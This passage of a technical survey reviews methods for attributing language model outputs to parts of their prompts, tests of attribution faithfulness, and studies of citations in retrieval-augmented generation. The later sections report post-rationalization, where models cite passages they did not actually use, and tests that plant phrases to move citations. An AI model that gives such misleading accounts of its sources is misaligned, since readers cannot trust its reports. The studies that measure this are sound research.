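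The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a property called stability. Liaw and colleagues prove that, for stable functions, halving the allowed error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations, whether the prompt has a thousand units or a million. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

The method has so far been tested only on Llama-3.2-1B, with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. The terms did shrink over the first four orders, but according to the paper, removing the passages one by one may be faster at that size. The method also needs access to the model's internals. Because it estimates leave-one-out values, two documents containing the same fact would still both score zero.

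### Models that return only text

An analyst who can't get probabilities can't carry out step 4 of the procedure, but can instead generate a new response from each shortened prompt and measure how similar it is to the original response. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does this for the words or phrases of a prompt. It represents each response by its word counts, with more weight on rarer words, and calculates the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical counts and 0 if the responses have no words in common. The score of a word or phrase is the average similarity over the prompts that contain it minus the average over those that don't. FeatureSHAP applies a similar approach to the parts of a coding request.

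TokenSHAP always includes the prompts with exactly one unit missing and can add random subsets. The published pseudocode sets the number of prompts to the smaller of two values where it should presumably use the larger, so code that follows it literally never adds a random subset. Without random subsets, TokenSHAP ranks the units in the same order as leave-one-out, so it also underrates duplicates. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding random subsets improved accuracy only when they sampled at least 40% of all subsets, which is about 400 for a prompt of ten units and over 400,000 for one of twenty.

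Even when every subset is tested, the difference between the two averages is not quite a Shapley value, because it doesn't weight subsets by size. For example, if a response needs three units together, each has a Shapley value of ⅓, but the averages differ by ¼.

The published test of TokenSHAP is weak. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words scored lower than the real ones. The real words scored 0.033 higher on average, but random scores also produced a gap of 0.017, so about half of the difference may not be due to the method.

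The similarity measure is a bigger problem for code. Changing `range(6)` to `range(8)` in the string function breaks a requirement but hardly affects the word counts, while renaming every variable changes the counts without breaking anything. For code, it may be better to replace the similarity measure with a test of the requirement. Two responses to the same prompt also differ by chance, so an analyst should first generate several responses to the complete prompt and see how similar they are.

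*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes ESCI, a method that avoids querying the target model for each new prompt. ESCI trains a small network on prompts and responses collected from the target model. The network assigns each pair an energy, a number that should be low if the prompt and response belong together and high if they don't. It also trains on two kinds of wrong pairs. The first kind matches the same prompts with responses from people or other models, which teaches the network the target's style. The second matches fragments of prompts with fragments of unrelated responses, which teaches it which content goes together. In a test with pairs of sentences on the same topic, a network trained only on the first kind picked the sentence that led to the response 57% of the time. Training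 on both kinds raised this to 95%.

A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a given response sentence. It is trained to select as few as possible while keeping the energy low for the sentences it selects and high for the rest. Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model, but the network needs no further queries for new prompts. The comparison method, a text-only version of LIME, fits a linear model to 1,000 new responses for every prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

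Rezaee and colleagues tested ESCI on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They generated one new biography from only the selected facts and one from only the remaining facts. Another model then judged how strongly each implied the original sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the first result minus the second, so higher is better:

| Who selected the facts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
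|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model that wrote the text, when asked | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI comes close to LIME while using a fraction of the resources per prompt. It does better than the models' own explanations only for Llama, though the paper makes the claim more broadly. The results also depend heavily on the measure. When Rezaee and colleagues measured the probability of the original sentence instead, ESCI scored 0.124 for Llama, LIME 0.421 and simple word matching 0.725, since the biographies repeat many facts word for word.

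ESCI's scores are also weaker evidence than an ablation. They reflect which sentences usually go together in the target model's responses, and the method removes nothing from the prompt in question. If a model ignores a requirement but happens to write code that matches it, ESCI could easily give the requirement a high score. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational and trained separate surrogates for different tasks. ESCI is better suited to screening many similar prompts than to settling a dispute about a single prompt.

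### Filling the gap

Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and he sometimes visits San Francisco. If we delete the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead. A change in the response could then come from the new meaning as well as the missing fact. In a coding request, deleting "six characters long" might leave a stray comma in a list, or leave a later phrase such as "of the same length" with nothing to refer to.

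An analyst can reduce the problem by removing complete sentences or list items and reading a few of the shortened prompts. The analyst can also replace the text with a placeholder, but the placeholder itself may affect the output.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, don't delete the token at all. They consider every token in the vocabulary that could stand in its place and average the probability of the response over these alternatives. If r is the response, the score of the prompt token at position i is

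Aᵢ = log [ p(r | prompt) / Σₜ B(t) p(r | prompt with t at position i) ]

B(t) is the probability of token t given the rest of the prompt, both before and after it. Language models predict only from left to right, so Shilpika and colleagues calculate B(t) with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of t after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens after t, then scale the results so they add up to 1.

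As an example with invented numbers, suppose a prompt contains the phrase "six characters long", and the rest of the prompt gives "six" a probability of 0.5 at that position, "eight" 0.4 and "ten" 0.1. The response has a probability of 0.6 with "six" and 0.1 with either alternative. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the score is log(0.6 / 0.35), or about 0.54. Because the average weights each token by its probability, unlikely tokens have little effect, and the comparison is mostly between natural prompts.

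But suppose the prompt also contains an example string of six characters, which makes "six" 99% likely. The average rises to 0.595 and the score falls to about 0.01. The number still matters to the response, but the rest of the prompt already implies it. As with other duplicate sources, a low score doesn't show that the model ignored the token.

A negative score means that the response would be more likely with other tokens in that position. Shilpika and colleagues found one in a prompt for Llama-3.2-1B that began with the label "Passage" and asked when a space probe was launched. The model gave a confused answer. The scores suggested that the label "Sentence" would work better, and the model gave a clear answer after that change.

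Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, on seven prompts. In most cases, the method did better than or about as well as five others, including LIME and gradient methods, on four measures of faithfulness. Seven prompts are too few for a firm ranking. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the sum has one term for every token in the vocabulary. For a prompt of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is three million alternative prompts. They suggest including only the most likely alternatives, but haven't tested this. The method doesn't need a model's weights or gradients, but it does need the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Most commercial interfaces don't provide these, so in practice the method is limited to models that the analyst can run.

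### What the model already knows

A source can also score close to zero because the model would have given the same answer without it. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that says the function `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the page hardly changes the answer, even though the page supports the answer.

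To study this, they trained models further on a collection of texts about cybersecurity. They then asked the models 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three based on texts that weren't in the extra training. If a passage's importance depended only on its content, its rank should have been the same before and after this training. But the rankings changed substantially for all four methods they tested. The overlap between the rankings before and after training, with the top ranks weighted most heavily, was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Some of this change may be a side effect, since further training can also alter how a model processes its input.

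Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label whether each passage was new to the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They conclude that the scores are unfaithful, which is fair if a score is supposed to show whether the model used the knowledge in a passage. But ablation measures whether the passage's presence changed the response, and a score near zero is correct for that question. It would be a mistake to discard the documentation page as irrelevant because of that score.

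Removing all the units at once and scoring the response again helps to interpret low scores. If the response's probability barely changes, the model didn't need the input to produce it. In the moon example, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so prior knowledge can't explain the two leave-one-out scores of zero. The analyst should then look for sources that duplicate each other and remove them together.

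## Testing whether attribution scores are faithful

An attribution method scores every unit, whether or not the scores reflect anything in the model. Random scores would also produce a heat map, and some of those maps would look sensible. Anyone who relies on the scores therefore needs a way to check them other than by how they look.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. If a judge is given a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

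Jacovi and Goldberg recommend testing faithfulness without human judgment. People can't tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they knew the reasoning they wouldn't need the explanation. The tests shouldn't use answer keys either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should show what led to it.

Showing that explanations help people doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users make better decisions, even though the choice of which words or punctuation to highlight is arbitrary.

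### Comparing scores with people

Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, compared attribution scores with where programmers look. They used eye-tracking data from 27 programmers who read and summarized Java methods, and had six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, summarize 68 of the same methods. They then used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to score how much each piece of code affected a model's summary. For each Java method, they calculated the rank correlation between these scores and how often, or for how long, the programmers had looked at each piece.

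For every model and gaze measure, the correlation between attribution scores and programmers' gaze was statistically significant for at most 22% of the Java methods, compared with 85% for the correlation between two models' scores. About 5% would be significant by chance, so scores and gaze may be related for some methods, but not in a consistent direction. The significant correlations were mostly near 0.5 or −0.5, and for every model they averaged close to zero or somewhat below. Closer agreement with the programmers' gaze was not associated with better summaries.

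Li and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be a poor measure of what a model relies on, or that models may summarize code differently from people. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of importance. Researchers treat long fixations as a sign of mental effort, so a programmer might look at a confusing line for a long time even if it adds little to the summary.

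A model can work in ways no person would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model gave the same answer 64% of the time, mostly with little loss of confidence. A faithful explanation of these unchanged answers would assign the question little importance, and most readers would think it was wrong.

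The same problem affects benchmarks that grade scores against evidence marked by people. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on recent Gemma and Qwen models, using 3,279 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. The models choose an answer without generating text. The paper's new method, also called Jevidence, predicts leave-one-out scores from the model's attention to each passage. On 20 of 24 models, the passage Jevidence ranked first was human-marked evidence more often than the passage leave-one-out ranked first.

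An approximation of leave-one-out therefore scored higher than leave-one-out itself. This makes sense only because the benchmark measures support, which Cheng and colleagues say is their aim. An annotator may mark every copy of duplicate evidence, which leave-one-out underrates.

Jevidence also often found the right evidence when the model had answered wrongly, and its results barely changed when the question contained a false proposed answer. This helps someone check the answer, but it may not explain why the model made a mistake, because the text that misled the model may be somewhere else.

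### The deletion and insertion tests

No one can observe a model's reasoning directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. The most common proxy assumes that removing an important unit should change the output more than removing an unimportant one. The deletion test works as follows:

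1. Rank the eligible units from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Remove the top unit and recalculate the log-probability of the original response, or whatever quantity the attribution scores explain.
3. Remove the next unit as well and recalculate, continuing until no eligible units remain.
4. Average the results. A low average is good, because it means that the probability fell early.
5. Do the same for random orders of the same units, and compare.

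The insertion test starts with all eligible units removed and adds them back, starting with the highest-ranked. A high average is good here because the most important units should restore the response quickly.

Suppose a request for the string function has four sentences: one for each of the three requirements and a closing "thank you". The log-probability of the saved function is −20. Removing the sentence about length lowers it by 15, the one about a repeated character by 10, the one about a number by 4, and the thanks by 1. These numbers are invented, and we assume that the effects simply add up. If the attribution scores rank the sentences in this order, the deletion test gives:

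| Sentences removed | Ranking by score | Average of all random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 1 | −35 | −27.5 |
| 2 | −45 | −35 |
| 3 | −49 | −42.5 |
| 4 | −50 | −50 |

The first and last rows are the same for every order, so we average the middle three. The ranking averages −43 and the random orders average −35, so the ranking passes. It is the best of the 24 possible orders. With more units, an analyst can draw a hundred random orders and report how many the ranking beats.

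Two common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are shortened versions of these tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing only the top few units, and sufficiency is the drop when only those units remain. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For the top two sentences, comprehensiveness is 25 and sufficiency is 5. All of these tests check only the order or choice of units, so scores of 15, 10, 4 and 1 get the same result as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. An analyst who cares about the sizes of the scores should also check how well they predict the effects of random ablations, as the linear datamodeling score does.

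Nguyen adds that a test of a language model should remove only the units that were eligible for credit, keep everything else fixed, and re-score the original response. In the translation of "The dog is black", suppose that only the English words were eligible for credit for *noir*. If the test also removed *Le chien est*, the probability of *noir* might fall sharply because those French words were missing, and the scores don't measure their influence.

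Generating a new response at each step would also measure something different. The new text would vary by chance, and a model can fill in missing facts from memory, as Rezaee and colleagues noted about their biographies. An analyst who has only text to work with can learn what the model can still write, but not what led to the original response.

Deletion and insertion tests can disagree when sources duplicate each other. Suppose two of four documents give the moon's diameter, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 with either or both and 0.1 with neither. A ranking puts one of the two first and the other last. In the insertion test, the probability reaches 0.9 with the first document and stays there, compared with an average of 0.72 for random orders. In the deletion test, it stays at 0.9 until the last document is removed, which is worse than random. The ranking helps find one document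 that is enough to support the answer, but not all the documents that must be removed to make the answer unlikely.

### How the form of removal affects the result

A deletion test that removes just one unit measures the same thing as leave-one-out, so leave-one-out gets the best possible score by definition if both use the same quantity. This helps explain why AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, often had the best top choice when Trinh and colleagues measured the drop in log-probability.

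Ju and colleagues showed that the same circularity can decide a whole comparison. They tested three attribution methods on a model that classifies sentences from film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE replaces the other words with meaningless padding. Ju and colleagues then changed the form of removal in the test (higher is better):

| Change made by the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
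|---|---|---|---|
| Delete high-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace high-ranked words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad low-ranked words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method outperforms the others on the test that most resembles it. Shilpika and colleagues' method averages over replacement tokens, and their deletion test also replaces tokens, so some of the method's good results may come from this similarity.

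Such tests are still useful for comparing methods for some purposes, although Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use them for comparison at all. If an analyst wants to know what would happen without a requirement, removing it gives the right answer by definition, and the test measures how well a method that needs less computation predicts that answer. For example, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared methods limited to the same small number of queries. On one dataset, removing the new method's top three segments lowered the response's average log-likelihood by 0.917, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for a random choice. This is good evidence that the new method finds influential segments with few queries, but not that removal is the best way to define influence.

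Removal can also create text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may then change because the input is strange. *AttributionLab* (2023) used image models built so that the important pixels were known in advance. When removal created unfamiliar images, the tests ranked attribution methods much less accurately.

Test results for language models can also depend on how words are removed. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores for a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For long film reviews, the win rate was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%), probably because deleting most of a review leaves very little to judge.

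*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that faithful scores predict the effects of the chosen changes to the input, and that the model has trained on the kind of input those changes create. Deleting whole requirements comes closer to meeting the second condition than deleting single words, because a request with one fewer requirement is still an ordinary request. But near the end of a deletion test, the prompt is almost empty and no longer resembles an ordinary request for the detailed program the model is scoring.

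The amount of text removed also affects test results. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, random scores beat six established methods, including Integrated Gradients, on sufficiency because they kept more words. They kept about 80 on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18.

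When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same share of words, random scores fell to last place on average for sufficiency, but most methods clearly beat them only when the test kept more than half of the input. Random scores tied with Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness for one of the two models. A fair deletion test should likewise compare a ranking with random orders that remove similar amounts of text, since a ranking that puts long documents first removes more at each step.

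*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three adjustable settings in a typical faithfulness test, so a tester could choose settings that favor a particular method. An analyst should fix the settings in advance and repeat the test with a second way of removing sentences. If a ranking beats random orders both when the test deletes sentences and when it replaces them with neutral text, the result is less likely to depend on how the sentences were removed.

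Another option is to test attribution methods on a task where the right attribution is known. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset of real sentences for testing subject–verb agreement. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, so a method should attribute the verb to "keys". This test doesn't require removing parts of the input, but it assumes that when the model gets the verb right, it does so by using the subject.

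### Scores that don't add up

Completeness, the property that scores add up to the total change in the output, is a poor substitute for removal tests, though checking it requires no removal. In Nguyen's experiments with OLMoE, the sum of the scores typically differed from the total change by 47%, even with 200 points, because the model switches between experts.

Yet the rankings beat random orders for 91% of the explained tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. A random ranking should do so about half the time, so these are good results, though Nguyen used only five random orders and changed 12 positions. Some of the advantage may also come from the start and turn markers, which received much of the credit, because removing them could disrupt the model whatever the question is.

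Scores with a larger completeness gap tended to do slightly worse on the tests, but the correlation was only −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Rejecting scores because they didn't add up to the required total would have discarded many useful rankings.

Conversely, scores can add up to the full change in the output and still be useless. If we assign the entire change to the first word of every prompt and zero to all other words, the scores are complete. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers use completeness as a measure of faithfulness, and that methods designed to be complete pass it trivially. Checking completeness can still reveal a programming error, but it only tests the total, and most users want to know which units matter.

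### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete scores can be uninformative even when they are calculated exactly. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if each input gets the score it would get on its own whenever the inputs' effects add up.

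Suppose someone uses such scores to decide whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed chances of a correct decision for models of the two kinds. Then, for any decision rule that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function from a broad class, which includes piecewise linear functions, and that the baseline extends beyond the immediate neighborhood of the input.

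Three functions of a single input show the idea behind the proof. The baseline is 0 and the real input is 1:

- f(x) = x, which is rising at x = 1
- f(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5 and 1 after that, which is flat at x = 1
- f(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that, which is falling at x = 1

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, so any complete method must give x a score of 1. We therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in x would raise, lower or not affect the output. For linear methods, the problem extends to models with many inputs, because adding functions of the other inputs to one of these functions doesn't change the score of x.

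Two functions can also behave identically near an input but get different scores. The constant function f(x) = 1 matches the second function near x = 1, but its score is 0. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the input raises the output, nor does a score of zero guarantee that the input is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as proof that some rules for admitting patients made no difference.

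The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict which way the output would change when an input changed, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tests didn't include language models.

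The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behavior. The plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input, though it can mislead for larger ones. Repeatedly changing the input and running the model also works. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that running the model about 20,000 times would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

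Questions about removing text often take much less computation to answer. An analyst can measure the effect of removing a document by running one forward pass without it, but can't infer that effect from a Shapley value, as the two documents about the moon showed.

Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because the method isn't complete there. The method may still fail on OLMoE, though. A better reply to the theorem is that scores may work well for the particular model and kind of input an analyst is studying, even if they can't work for every possible model. The deletion and insertion results are evidence of this for short answers from OLMoE.

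Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input. For coding requests, an analyst could use the scores to predict which requirements the program would stop meeting if they were left out of the prompt. The analyst could then leave out each of these requirements in turn, generate several programs, and run the tests to see how often the predictions were right.

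## Responses that cite their own sources

A system can have the model cite passages as it writes, instead of scoring them afterward. The usual setup, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches a collection for passages related to the question, numbers them and puts them in the prompt. The model then writes a marker such as [2] after each statement. Similarly, a coding model can cite requirement identifiers in its code comments.

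Citations take little extra computation, and readers already know how to use them. But the model generates a citation marker such as [2] like the rest of its output, predicting it from everything before it, including the statement it has just written. The marker may therefore point to a passage that the statement didn't come from.

### Support and use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between support and influence to citations. It calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote.

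Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the passages in the prompt names Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that passage, so the citation is correct. But the model also learned the answer in training, so it may have produced "Berlin" without using the passage and then cited a passage that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The output looks the same either way, so reading it can't show whether the model used the passage. An analyst could test this by changing the passage to name Bonn and asking again.

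A reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true needs just a supporting passage, wherever the model got the statement. It matters whether the model used the passage when answers are supposed to follow the documents. If a software library changes a default setting and updates its documentation, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old value and cite the page that now contradicts it.

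### Rewarding citations that the model needs

*SelfCite* uses ablation, which ContextCite applies to finished responses, to teach a model to cite. Let r be a statement in the response, C the full context and E the cited sentences. The reward has two parts:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is the comprehensiveness measure from the deletion tests, and the hold is sufficiency with the sign reversed, so higher is better for both. When we add them, the terms for the full context cancel:

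reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

In an invented example, a statement has a probability of 0.8 with the full context, 0.1 without the cited sentences and 0.6 with only those sentences. The drop is 2.08, the hold is −0.29 and the reward is 1.79. If the citation leaves out one of two necessary sentences, the probability with only the cited text might be 0.2, which would lower the reward to 0.69. As with other ablation scores, the reward is near zero if the model already knows the fact, so it does little to prevent post-rationalization.

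The training procedure has three steps:

1. A model that can already cite answers questions about long documents with numbered sentences.
2. For each statement, the model generates ten alternative citations, and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. It skips citations of more than 384 tokens unless they contain a single sentence. The statements themselves stay the same.
3. A method called SimPO trains the model to prefer the responses with the new citations over the originals.

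Step 2 also works without training, but it then has to run for every response. The starting model was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on 45,000 examples with citations. Step 3 used 2,000 pairs of documents and questions.

The citations chosen in step 2 were slightly longer than the originals, which could simply teach the model to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citations. On HotpotQA, training with these added sentences raised the citation score from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without them lowered it to 60.5.

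That score is an F1 score, which combines two measures: how well the cited text supports each statement, and how many of the citations are relevant. GPT-4o judged both. Across the five datasets of the LongBench-Cite benchmark, the averages were:

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite with 256 ablations | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B after SimPO training | 77.9 |
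| Training and best of ten | 79.1 |

The training hardly affected the answers, whose correctness score went from 69.6 to 69.8.

The reward measures whether the model used the text it cites, while the benchmark measures whether that text supports the model's statements. The results therefore show that text the model relies on also tends to support its statements, but they don't directly show that the trained model's citations are more faithful. ContextCite's lower score also doesn't mean that it is worse at finding what a model used, especially since it ran on a different version of Llama 3.1.

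### Building the answer from numbered sentences

Another approach restricts what the model can see when it writes each sentence. In Wan, Hirsch and colleagues' *GenerationPrograms* (2025), a model reads the question and the numbered source sentences, then writes a short program that can paraphrase a sentence, compress it, or fuse several sentences into one. Software runs the program by making a separate model call for each operation, and the results form the answer.

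One question was whether public schools should teach religious education. Without the short instruction that accompanied each operation, the program was:

```python
paraphrase(S4)
fusion(S6, S7)
compression(S12)
fusion(S15, S16)
```

Sentence S6 suggests that students look at how religion relates to the progress of science. S7 gives the example of calculus and trigonometry and connects them with the spread of Islam. For the second line of the program, a model received these two sentences and an instruction to highlight the historical connection. It combined the suggestion and the example into one sentence, and the software added the citations [6][7]. The comparison method, ALCE, has the model write the answer and citations together. On the same question, ALCE attached 20 citations to a single sentence about the benefits of religious education.

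The program records which source sentences went into each output sentence. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary citation, because the call that wrote the sentence was not given the other sources. However, the model that wrote the program was given all of them and could include their content in an instruction. A call can also add facts the model learned in training. Wan and colleagues used another model to check whether each operation's output followed from its inputs, and it did in 95.5% of cases on the LFQA question set and 85.8% on ASQA. They could then repair only the operations that failed, by generating five new outputs for each and taking the first that passed.

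With GPT-4o, citation quality improved substantially. The table gives F1 scores for citations of individual sentences:

| Method | ASQA | LFQA | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 54.2 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| GenerationPrograms | 79.4 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| GenerationPrograms with repairs | 83.4 | 85.5 | not reported |

Part of the gain comes because the method is designed to cite every sentence, while ALCE left 36% of its sentences on LFQA without a citation.

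The effect on answer quality is less clear. On ASQA, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 42.3% to 41.0%. On LFQA, a measure of overlap with the reference answers' wording fell from 39.9 to 32.3. But a model-based measure of correctness showed no significant difference, and two people who rated 25 pairs of answers scored GenerationPrograms higher, at 4.3 against 3.8 out of 5. The lower overlap probably reflects a different style more than worse answers. LFQA has only 45 questions, though, so none of these comparisons is very precise. The method took 12.7 seconds per question, compared with 3.7 for ALCE.

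Wan and colleagues exclude tasks that require complex reasoning. This rules out most programming, since a function is not a paraphrase of its requirements.

They also ran the method in reverse, giving the model a finished answer and asking for a program that would recreate it. The source sentences in these programs matched human annotations with an F1 score of 47.4, compared with 7.8 when the model was asked directly for citations. The reverse method is better understood as a way to find support for an answer than as a way to find the sources that contributed to it, which is how the paper describes it. The answers were existing reference answers, and a program that could have produced a text doesn't show how someone actually wrote it.

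### How often cited sources support the text

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. Someone who clicks a link and skims the page could easily miss that it doesn't support the claim.

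More searching reduced the share of claims that the models' cited sources supported. When the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models were overloaded with information. Their scoring may understate support, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, when the citation may belong only to the last one.

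*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 78% to 94% of citations were supported on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench. The benchmarks use different systems and questions, and they may also use different standards for support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested clinical answers that support each claim with word-for-word quotes. For GPT-5.4-mini, the quotes supported 62.4% of claims under a strict standard and 99.5% under a lenient one. The strict rate was 77.2% for claims shorter than 25 words and 51.5% for those of 35 words or more. A support rate is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used, and splitting long sentences before checking them makes it easier to see which part lacks support.

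The judges in these studies are usually language models, which also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight such judges on a deliberately difficult set in which only 18.4% of claims had support. Their F1 scores for identifying supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with differences too small to identify the best one. People should therefore check a sample of a judge's decisions.

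Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, investigated where unsupported statements originate in deep research systems, which write long reports from web searches. In these systems, some agents search and summarize, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In three open systems, cited sources supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation.

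Hirsch and colleagues compared each unsupported sentence with the input to the last agent. If that agent had passed on its input and citations correctly, they repeated the test on the agent that supplied the input. In the best of the three systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of errors began with the orchestrator. Only about 31% of all errors involved content that was missing from the agent's input. The rest were citation errors, such as relying on uncited notes or dropping a citation. The automatic labels matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences, so these shares are approximate.

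On a larger set of questions, telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving it the original snippets instead of the notes worked equally well. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gain could be quite different.

### How often models use what they cite

Testing whether a model used the passage it cites requires changing the input. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from cited answers by Command R+, a model trained for RAG, added each phrase to a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

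Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, for 3% on one based on other web pages, and never in the control. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

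The control matters most when the altered passage is one that the answer already cites for something else. The researchers chose passages that the model had cited, so the citation rate without planting is 100%. With planting, the model still cites them 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization without the control.

The planting test shows that a few matching words can move a citation, but not that the answer came from memory, since the article about Ledger was in the prompt both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the planted words are in the cited passage, so the model may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

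Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers came from memory. They looked for a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If they changed 1982 to 1955, an answer of 1955 must have come from the passages and an answer of 1982 from memory.

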